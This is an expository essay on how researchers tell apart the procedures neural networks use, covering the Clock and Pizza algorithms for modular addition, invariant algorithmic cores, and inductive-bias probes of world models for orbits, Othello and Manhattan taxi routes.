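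Anderson's example is an experiment in which people decide whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. In one theory, the mind rotates a picture of the letter in small steps. In the other, it stores a list of facts about the letter's lines, including an angle, and changes the angle in equally small steps. Both theories predict the same behaviour, so behavioural evidence can refute both but can't show which one is correct.

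Under the theorem, an experiment tests a representation together with the processes that use it, and a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. This doesn't imply that behaviour is uninformative. In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. Hayes-Roth objected, among other things, to the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories, and to the idea that a model deserves equal credibility because someone can make it fit the same data.

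Anderson accepted that decisive physiological data could settle the matter. Researchers who study neural networks can read every weight and activation, which is the equivalent of having complete physiological data.

### Adding angles

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two ways a network could add modulo p. The first, which they call Clock, comes from an earlier study by Neel Nanda and others. Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. Let w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents a as the point

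Eₐ = (cos(wa), sin(wa))

and b in the same way. With p = 12 and k = 1, this is a clock face with the numbers 30° apart. (Angles here start at 0 and increase with the number.)

Clock then adds the two angles, using the standard identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it compares the resulting point with the point for each candidate answer c. The logit for c is

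cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

which is largest when c is the correct answer.

For 3 + 5 modulo 12, the angles are 90° and 150°, which add up to 240°, the position of 8. The logit for 8 is 1, and the logits for 7 and 9 are cos(30°), or about 0.87. For 1 + 7, the angles are 30° and 210°, which also add up to 240°, so the logits are the same. In Clock, the logit for the correct answer is 1 for every pair of numbers.

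The identities require the network to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies each token's value by a weight that can depend on other tokens.

### Averaging points

The second procedure, Pizza, needs no multiplication of the two inputs. It takes the average of the two points, which is the midpoint of the line between them:

(Eₐ + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

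The midpoint's direction depends on the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 3 + 5, the midpoint lies at 120°, half of 8's angle of 240°, and 0.87 from the centre. For 9 + 11, which is also 8 modulo 12, it lies on the opposite side, at 300°. All pairs with the same sum modulo 12 have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line. The region closest to each line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices.

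To turn the line into an answer, the network has to double the angle, since 120° and 300° both double to 240° once full turns are removed. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos(2t)

and the ReLU, the simple nonlinear function in these networks' MLPs, provides absolute values: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives an approximation to sin(2t). For 3 + 5, the result is the point (−0.32, −0.61), at an angle of about 243°. Its logits are 0.69 for 8, 0.61 for 9 and 0.58 for 7, so the approximation is good enough to choose the right answer. In general, the logit for c is close to

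|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

This is Clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. The correct answer's logit is therefore no longer constant, as these four sums show. They all equal 8 modulo 12.

| Sum | Distance between the numbers | Correct logit in Clock | Correct logit in Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
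| 1 + 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint is the same for 2 + 8 and 3 + 9, although those sums have different answers. In both cases, Pizza gives every possible answer a logit of 0, so the logits don't identify the correct one.

The factor does not depend on the details of the absolute-value step. Zhong and colleagues prove that any combination of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) that treats a and b alike equals cos(w(a−b)/2) times a function of a + b. They therefore identify Pizza by its logit pattern rather than by a particular circuit. They also report that real networks use more complicated circuits than the one above.

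### Repairing the failures

With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some nearly are. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because numbers that are almost opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks, trained with p = 59, used the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For 0 + 26, the factor is only 0.03 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44, so adding the logits from the three circles gives a clear answer.

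When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in this network's embeddings, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for pairs at certain distances. Accuracy was 91.4% with the six largest components of the embeddings, which form three circles, though a footnote gives 99.7% for the three main circles. With all six circles, accuracy was 100%.

Each of the other three circles placed the numbers at twice their angle on one of the main circles, so numbers almost opposite each other on the main circle were almost together on its companion. In the clock-face example, 1 and 7 both move to 60°. Their midpoint is there too, and reversing its sign gives 240°, the position of 8. For 4 + 4, the reversed midpoint points to the wrong answer, so the companion must have less weight than the main circle. At half weight, it changes the correct answers' logits in the table from 1, 0.87, 0.50 and 0 to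 0.50, 0.62, 0.75 and 0.50, and Pizza no longer fails on any of the four sums. In the trained network, however, the companions contributed little. By themselves they gave only 16.7% accuracy, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that they were left over from an earlier stage of training.

### Which measurements separate the networks

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which the model could not use to multiply. Both solved the task, and both had embeddings that formed nearly perfect circles. Two other measurements differed between the models, but a researcher who had checked only the answers and embeddings would have concluded that they worked in the same way.

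| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 | Logits |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% | Gradients at the embeddings |

Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct logit varies among pairs that are equally far apart:

q = (average over d of the standard deviation of correct logits with b − a = d) / (standard deviation of all correct logits)

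In an ideal Pizza network, pairs at the same distance have the same correct logit, so q is 0. In an ideal Clock network, the correct logit never varies, so both standard deviations are 0 and q is undefined. The score of 0.85 for the network with ordinary attention therefore reflects departures from the ideal Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues unexpectedly found that this network's correct logits depended on the sum a + b.

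Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. It is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to Eₐ and E_b. Pizza depends only on Eₐ + E_b, so the two gradients are identical and the score is 100%. Constant attention presumably makes this result likely, since it gives both tokens the same weight. In Clock, the gradients point at the angles w(c−b) and w(c−a), so their cosine similarity is cos(w(a−b)), which averages 0 over all pairs. The network with ordinary attention scored 33%, so it matched neither procedure exactly.

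The best evidence that the constant-attention network uses Pizza comes from its logits. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time and compared the network's logits with the two formulas. Pizza's formula explained about 99% of the variance and Clock's about 75%. Because the formulas differ by only one factor and have a correlation of about 0.90, each will fit fairly well wherever the other is true, so the 75% isn't partial evidence for Clock.

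A linear probe should also distinguish the ideal procedures, if it is applied at the right step. After Clock has added the angles, cos(w(a+b)) is one of its coordinates, so a linear probe can read it perfectly. From Pizza's midpoints, the best linear prediction of cos(w(a+b)) has an R² of exactly 0 over all pairs, because cos(w(a+b)) consists of products of a function of a and a function of b, while the midpoint contains only sums. As with the exclusive or, the probe would fail even though any midpoint away from the centre determines the modular sum. After Pizza's absolute-value step, a linear probe could read cos(w(a+b)) there too.

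How much behaviour can reveal therefore depends on how much of the output the experimenter records. The networks choose the same answer on all 3,481 inputs, so a record of only those answers can't distinguish them. Distance irrelevance can separate them using the logits, without access to the activations. Gradient symmetricity isn't a behavioural measure in the same sense, because computing it requires access to the embeddings and the computation that follows them. Even a complete record of the logits doesn't establish which procedure produced them, because a table containing all 59 × 59 × 59 logits would reproduce either network's output exactly without adding angles or averaging points.

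Zhong and colleagues used both measures on a larger set of models in which they varied the strength of attention. They replaced the attention weights M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J gives every token the same weight and α runs from 0 to 1. Among the one-layer models with circular embeddings, low values of α led to Pizza-like scores and high values to Clock-like scores, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider models needed a higher α before they changed. Some models had intermediate scores, perhaps because they used Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

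Most models fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer models and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. In the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those procedures for future work.

### One algorithm or two?

Two 2025 papers by largely the same team argued that the differences between Clock and Pizza had been overstated. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes Clock and Pizza as versions of one method, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, if p is a product of numbers with no common factors, one can add modulo each factor separately and combine the results. For example, 12 = 3 × 4, so to add 3 and 5 modulo 12, one can compute the sum modulo 3, which is 2, and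 modulo 4, which is 0. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 8.

The number 59 is prime, so it has no smaller factors except 1. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. A neuron with frequency 17, for instance, responds similarly to numbers that are 7 apart, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 modulo 59. On that neuron's circle, 1, 8 and 15 are neighbours. The neuron is active for a range of neighbouring answers, which they call an approximate coset. Neurons with other frequencies are active for different ranges, and the correct answer is the one that lies in all of these ranges.

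They also work out how many frequencies this requires. If the network adds m randomly chosen ones, the total logit for answer c is

h(c) = Σ cos(2πf(c − a − b)/p)

with one term for each frequency f. They prove that, with probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm whenever

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so five frequencies are enough. The required number grows only with the logarithm of p, and the number of frequencies in trained networks grew in about the same way.

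The evidence for individual neurons is strong in the first layer. McCracken and colleagues found that the input to a neuron's ReLU is close to

cos(2πfa/p + φ) + cos(2πfb/p + φ′)

where φ and φ′ shift the two waves. In networks without attention, they could replace every neuron in up to four layers with fitted waves and still get 100% accuracy. In transformers, layers after the first also needed waves that depended directly on a + b.

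This account covers Clock and Pizza by describing them less precisely. The formula for h(c) is Clock's logit summed over frequencies, without the factor that distinguishes Pizza. McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits can be very different, and compare them to two programs for the same graph search, one with a linked list and the other with a queue.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that both kinds of network also have the same internal representation. If the two shifts in a first-layer neuron are equal, its input can be rewritten as

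(cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ

where θₐ = 2πfa/p and θ_b = 2πfb/p. The two brackets are the coordinates of Eₐ + E_b, twice Pizza's midpoint. All the neurons with the same frequency then read one two-dimensional disc. If the shifts differ, the neurons can keep the two angles separate, and their inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring, which has one angle for each number. Neither case produces Clock's circle, where only the sum of the angles remains.

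They tested this on 703 trained networks of each of four types. Two types were the transformers with constant and ordinary attention. The other two had no attention and either added the embeddings or concatenated them. The neurons' two shifts were nearly equal in both kinds of transformer. They also examined one of Zhong and colleagues' published models of each kind. In both models, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation among neurons with the same frequency, and the points formed a disc, even though Zhong and colleagues had presented one of the models as Clock. The points formed a torus only in networks that concatenated the embeddings.

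If so, a linear probe for cos(w(a+b)) on these values should mostly fail on both transformers. It may do somewhat better on the models with ordinary attention, because a few of their neurons contain a term that depends on the sum, and a probe can detect a component that accounts for very little of the variance.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all four types carry out one map, which sends a pair of angles on the torus to their sum on the circle:

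(cos u, sin u, cos v, sin v) → (cos(u+v), sin(u+v))

On this account, the networks differ only in how they break this map into stages. Transformers first flatten the torus into a disc by adding the embeddings, while networks that place the embeddings side by side go straight from torus to circle. But any network that puts the numbers on circles and answers correctly must carry out this map in some form, so the map is close to a restatement of the task. The disc is more informative, because a network could have solved the task without it.

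Their tests of the 2023 measures also found a difference between the two transformers, although neither measure always identified the type of attention. The statistical distance between the two types' distributions was 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, compared with 1.35 for the two types of network without attention. The second distance is hard to reconcile with the claim that the transformers are nearly the same in every respect. Both findings can be true, however, because the disc describes neurons at the 3,481 real inputs, while a gradient describes what would happen if an embedding moved slightly to a point that no number occupies.

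### When procedures count as different

If two procedures count as the same whenever they always give the same answers, then Clock, Pizza and a memorised table are all the same procedure. That definition is too broad for anyone who wants to know how a model works. Anderson's theorem suggests a narrower definition, in which two procedures are the same if a one-to-one translation matches their states at every step. Anderson agreed with critics that the distinction between two theories is almost meaningless when such a translation exists between them.

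The ideal forms of Clock and Pizza are different by this standard. The midpoint of two points on a circle determines the two points unless it is the centre, so Pizza still has information about a − b at a stage where Clock has only the sum. No one-to-one translation connects these two states. Hayes-Roth's objection about invertible functions allows for this, since two theories can agree on every answer without being translations of each other.

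McCracken and colleagues count procedures as the same if they follow the same general plan. This definition helps find what many networks have in common, but it would not have predicted which sums each network gets wrong after an experimenter removes most of its circles. When Zhong and colleagues removed them, the constant-attention network failed at particular distances and the other network did not. So the two networks do differ, even if "Clock" is a poor description of the second.

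Anyone who claims that two models use the same procedure should say what would count as a difference. Interventions can reveal differences between models that give the same answers, but in small networks that compute Boolean functions, several explanations can pass the same causal tests. Researchers can also train the models on a new task and test what carries over from the original one, as they have done with models of planetary orbits.

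### Structure shared across training runs

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for what stays the same across models trained from different random weights. The method finds directions in the activations that vary a lot across inputs and also have a large effect on the output. Together, these directions form a core if the model still works with only them and falls to near chance without them. Schiffman then fits a linear operator, a matrix that predicts how the core's coordinates change from one step to the next, and compares the operators from different models.

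Three small transformers trained on sequences from a four-state random process each had a core of 3 dimensions out of 64. The cores lay in almost perpendicular directions, so a probe trained on one model would be of little use on another without adjustment. But after the best linear matching of their coordinates, the cores had a correlation of about 0.99, and their operators matched the process that generated the sequences.

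Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53. All three showed grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. Compact cores appeared at about the same time as the jump in test accuracy. The operator for adding 1 to the input then consisted of rotations, which Schiffman's method found without assuming them. The three models used different sets of frequencies.

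The rotations are limited evidence of the procedure a model used. Adding 1 modulo 53 returns to the starting number after 53 additions, so an operator that describes each addition exactly must return the core to its starting point after 53 applications. Such an operator can only rotate the core's coordinates or leave them unchanged, apart from a choice of axes. A list of 53 numbers with a 1 at the correct answer and 0 elsewhere would meet this condition, however the model had found the answer. So would Clock and Pizza, at the stage where they have the angle of the sum. The cores therefore help to identify structure that the task imposes on different models, but they don't show whether a model multiplied or averaged to find the answer.

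When Schiffman continued training with a penalty on large weights, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50. About the same number of dimensions were still enough to do the task, but many more had to be removed to stop the model from doing it. Spreading the work over more frequencies reduces the penalty because it depends on the squares of the weights. One frequency with strength 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two with strength ½ add only ½ in total. Ablating a few directions may therefore disable a model soon after grokking but have little effect on the same model later, even though its answers have not changed.

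Schiffman also found shared cores in six pretrained language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 32B. A single direction in the later layers controlled whether each model preferred a singular or a plural verb. Removing it destroyed subject–verb agreement, and reversing it made the models prefer the wrong form. On a harder task, the models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A core at the last token was enough to produce the right name, and reversing it produced the wrong one, but removing it left performance largely intact. Performance fell close to chance only when Schiffman also removed a second core, at the repeated name.

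## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction and what it generalises to

When a model answers every possible input correctly, as the modular addition models do, more tests of the same task can't reveal much about its procedure. Researchers can still give the model a new task and see what carries over. Planetary motion suits this kind of experiment because two very different procedures predict it well. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, so one can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue the curve. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force:

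F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Unlike the ellipses, the law also applies to problems other than orbits.

Even a perfect prediction can leave the law of force undetermined. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object moving in a circle of radius 1 at speed 1. An attraction that weakens with the square of the distance can produce this motion, and so can one that grows in proportion to the distance. No recording of the circle, however long, could distinguish the two laws. Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 would distinguish them, because its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second.

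### Retraining as a behavioural experiment

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to trained models using a method called an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is the way a learner extends a few examples to new cases. The probe examines the model's predictions, not its activations. The experimenter first decides which state a correct model of the domain should track, such as the board in Othello, and generates a small dataset whose labels depend only on that state. The experimenter then fine-tunes a copy of the model, which means training it further on the new data, and records its predictions on other inputs. Repeating this many times with different labels shows which inputs the model treats as alike.

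For a task with yes/no labels, there are two measures:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

R-IB measures whether the model makes similar predictions for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether its predictions differ for inputs in different states. Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line and moves right (R) or left (L). The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR and RRRL both end at position 3. The table gives invented predictions for these four sequences, in that order, from four fine-tuned copies of two models.

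| Copy | Model that goes by position | Model that goes by the last move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The model that predicts from position always gives the same prediction for sequences that end in the same place, so its R-IB is 1. Its D-IB is ½, the best that can be expected when a coin flip decides each position's label. The model that predicts from the last move has an R-IB of ½ and a D-IB of ¼. A model that gave every input the same prediction would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0, so neither measure is enough alone. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

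### From orbits to forces

The main experiment used a transformer with 109 million weights, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each input listed the positions of the sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values. On new systems, the model predicted the next position very accurately. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position, and about 1,000 times smaller for predictions 100 steps ahead.

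Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with labels that were linear functions of this state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. Because the labels were continuous, the researchers measured the distance between the predictions for two inputs across all the copies. They compared these distances with those from an "oracle" that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

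They then tested force directly. They fine-tuned the model on orbits from our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. In another version, they fine-tuned it to predict only the strength of the force, using about 9,000 simulated two-body systems. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise the model's predictions. They ran it on five samples, which they call galaxies:

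| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The oracle, which averaged the forces at the two most similar known states, yielded Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample.

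The formulas are weak evidence for that conclusion. All five describe the same fine-tuned model, evaluated on different random points from one test set. A single function can't follow five different laws on samples from the same source, so the disagreement more likely means the search found no stable formula. The second formula is practically a constant, because the planets' masses are at most 0.001, which makes the inner cosine almost exactly 1. The formulas do confirm that the predictions were far from Newton's law, since the same search succeeded with the oracle.

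Another problem is that a light planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so even a model that applied Newton's law perfectly could not work out the strength of the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, but the model then had to learn a separate constant for every orbit.

But missing masses can't explain all of the failure. In the solar-system experiment, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, both of which move visibly, and its scores were about as poor. The formula for that model was m₁/exp(r), which at least grows with one of the masses and falls with distance.

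### Did fine-tuning damage the model?

The experiment measures how the model adapts to fine-tuning, which changes the weights that contain whatever the model has learned. In a direct reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning destroyed the physics it was supposed to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with probes on the unchanged model, using 50 test sets with physical settings outside the original training range.

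| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Nonlinear probe, model unchanged | 0.88 | 22.5 |
| Linear regression on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 81.5 |

They found that fine-tuning had greatly changed the activations in the later layers. Among the neurons that changed most, the strongest correlations with speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while those with mass stayed the same. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This plausibly explains the result of the solar-system experiment, though a fall of 0.15 is modest for what they call erasure. The explanation doesn't apply to the experiment on the strength of the force, where the stars' masses ranged from 0.5 to 5.

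Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested models that predicted a star's explosion badly. Linear probes for the star's internal energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised this to 0.71, presumably because the models learned the new task from the labels.

The correlation of 0.91 shows that force is decodable, which doesn't contradict Vafa and colleagues, because a model can encode information without using it to learn a new task. The probe also doesn't show that the model uses force to predict orbits, since Internò and colleagues didn't intervene on it. They also chose the probe's layer by its performance on the 50 test sets, which would inflate the correlation somewhat.

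Force may even be decodable from a model that never computes it. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

and the force is the acceleration multiplied by the planet's mass. An activation that contains two known positions and an accurate prediction of the third therefore lets a linear probe read the approximate acceleration, whether the prediction came from Newton's law or from an ellipse. A regression on the raw input doesn't have the predicted position, so its score of 0.45 is too low a floor. A better one would add the model's own prediction to the input.

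In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the failure to the original training. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, each of the 7,000 coordinate values has its own embedding, and at the start of training the embeddings contain no information about which values are neighbours. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from the embeddings with an R² of only 0.86. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit using the probe's coordinates, the points formed four fuzzy clouds instead of a circle. They argue that a model with such inaccurate coordinates can't calculate distances well enough to obtain the force.

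Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates, and varied how many past positions each model could use. With two positions, probes decoded the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the parameters of the ellipse with about 0.9. With 100 positions, the scores were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. They call the first model Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The names fit the inputs, since two positions determine the next one under Newton's law, while a longer stretch makes it easier to fit a curve. But probes can decode both the force and the ellipse from both models, and without interventions the scores don't show which one either model uses. The Keplerian models also predicted more accurately, so a researcher who selected models by accuracy would have kept them.

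In the latest related experiment, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the fine-tuning but varied the original training. They trained similar transformers on two-body orbits, fine-tuned each with 25 force values per orbit, and measured the cosine between the predicted and true directions of the force, which is 1 when the two agree. Over 16 test cases, the ordinary model averaged 0.337. A version that used positions relative to the star, and also learned to predict how its own activations would change over time, averaged 0.544 and did better than the ordinary model in 13 cases.

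Both models were fine-tuned the same way, so the fine-tuning method can't explain the difference between them. The original training affects what carries over. Higher accuracy on orbits did not reliably mean better transfer, because another version predicted positions more accurately but did worse on forces. Still, 0.544 is far below 1, and each average comes from a single training run.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without changing their weights. Each prompt contained a planet's positions and ten of its 450 force values, but did not identify the values as forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. Much stronger models have replaced these since 2025, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

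### Positions on a line and Othello boards

The same method gives clearer results for tasks with discrete states. Vafa and colleagues applied it to the walker on a line of five positions (a "lattice") and to Othello, assigning a random label to each position or board. Their pretrained models all predicted a legal next move between 99.2% and 100% of the time. The comparison models learned the new labels starting from random weights.

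| Model | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, random weights | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba, random weights | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba, pretrained | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

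On the line task, pretraining made all three models treat sequences that end in the same place more similarly. On Othello, it gave the transformer no such improvement and made it worse at telling different boards apart. This seems hard to reconcile with the earlier evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to choose moves.

The two findings are compatible because a model scores well on R-IB only if it bases its answer on the board and ignores everything else in its activations, such as which discs the latest move flipped. All the Othello test sequences rearranged the same moves, so a model that represented the board perfectly could still lose points by using the order of the moves.

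Another result from the same study suggests that pretraining taught the transformer something useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues trained the models to report which colour had more discs, using far more data. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Models that scored better on the inductive bias measures tended to do better on such tasks, but the transformer's improvement would have been hard to predict from its own scores.

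The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. When Vafa and colleagues increased the fine-tuning set from 10 examples to 500, the pretrained transformer's R-IB on Othello fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. Increasing the number of training steps from 10 to 500 made much less difference. Each pair of scores therefore applies only to a particular combination of model and fine-tuning set. The transformer did not come close to 1 on both measures with any size of fine-tuning set.

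If the models don't rely on the board, they might rely on the set of legal next moves, which is all that pretraining required them to get right. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves. Vafa and colleagues therefore calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.46 on the first and 0.63 on the second, so it was more likely to confuse boards that allow the same moves. The other four kinds of model showed the same pattern. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a Mamba model to write out the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

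The split scores could also arise because states with the same legal moves tend to resemble each other. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow every move, while 1 and 5 each forbid one. Two different positions are on average 1.3 steps apart if they have the same legal moves and 2.3 steps apart if they don't. A model that represents position slightly imprecisely would therefore confuse positions with the same legal moves more often, even if legal moves had no influence on how it grouped them. Comparing only pairs that are equally far apart would separate the two explanations. For Othello, the errors in the written-out boards are better evidence, because the wrong board can be checked against the right one move by move.

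### Taxi routes

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from much of the same team, used no fine-tuning. The team trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". The underlying map had 4,580 intersections, and the state was the current intersection and the destination.

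They first explain why legal next moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the state. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a model that chose columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it had no information about the board. Two different boards may allow the same next moves until a column fills up many moves later.

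Their tests therefore use longer continuations. The compression test takes two routes that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes to different states and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that are legal from one state but not the other. The model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%. For distinction, the table gives recall, the share of true differences that the model reproduced.

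| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear probe for the intersection | Compression | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with varied traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random routes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first two columns suggest that the models track the taxi's location almost perfectly, but the last two don't. The training data partly explains the low recall. A model trained on shortest routes should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and the test counts every such turn as missing. This doesn't explain the low compression scores, because the shortest remaining route depends only on the current intersection and the destination, however the taxi got there.

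The compression test is very strict, however. A pair of routes fails if even one continuation is accepted after one route and rejected after the other, so a single turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other is enough to fail the pair. The authors also report results for other thresholds and acceptance rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) follows up this work with a method that doesn't need a sensitive threshold.

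In a more practical test, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of a model's chosen turns with other legal ones while it was giving directions, always leaving a possible route to the destination. Without these detours, the model trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 99% of the time. This fell to 69% when they replaced 1% of turns at random, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The model trained on random routes still succeeded 97% of the time when they replaced half of all turns. It had passed the compression test only half the time, so it was less fragile in use than that score suggests.

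The training data for the models trained on shortest routes contained no wrong turns, so a detour is also a distribution shift for them. These models may have represented the intersection well on ordinary routes but not after a detour. Repeating the probe after each detour would show whether the location was still decodable when the model gave wrong directions.

### An oscillator and three numerical methods

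Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, approached the question from the other direction. Instead of asking what a model would do on a new task, they listed procedures it might be using and looked inside it for their intermediates. Their system was a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. From a series of positions x and velocities v at equal intervals Δt, the model had to predict the next pair. If ω is the speed of the oscillation, the exact rule is

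next x = cos(ωΔt) x + (sin(ωΔt)/ω) v

next v = −ω sin(ωΔt) x + cos(ωΔt) v

The four coefficients form the matrix exponential exp(AΔt), where the matrix A describes the spring. Kantamneni and colleagues considered three ways the model could make the prediction. It could use this exact matrix, approximate it with the first few terms of a Taylor series, or combine several past states using a linear multistep method. The corresponding intermediates are exp(AΔt), powers of AΔt such as (AΔt)³, and AΔt itself.

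They trained 25 small transformers of different sizes and tested them in four ways. The third test reversed the usual probe by predicting the activation from the intermediate. In the fourth, they replaced an activation with this prediction and checked whether the model still did better than always guessing the average.

| Test | Multistep | Taylor series | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe R² for the intermediate | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
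| Correlation between probe score and model accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of an activation's variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of models that beat guessing after the replacement | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

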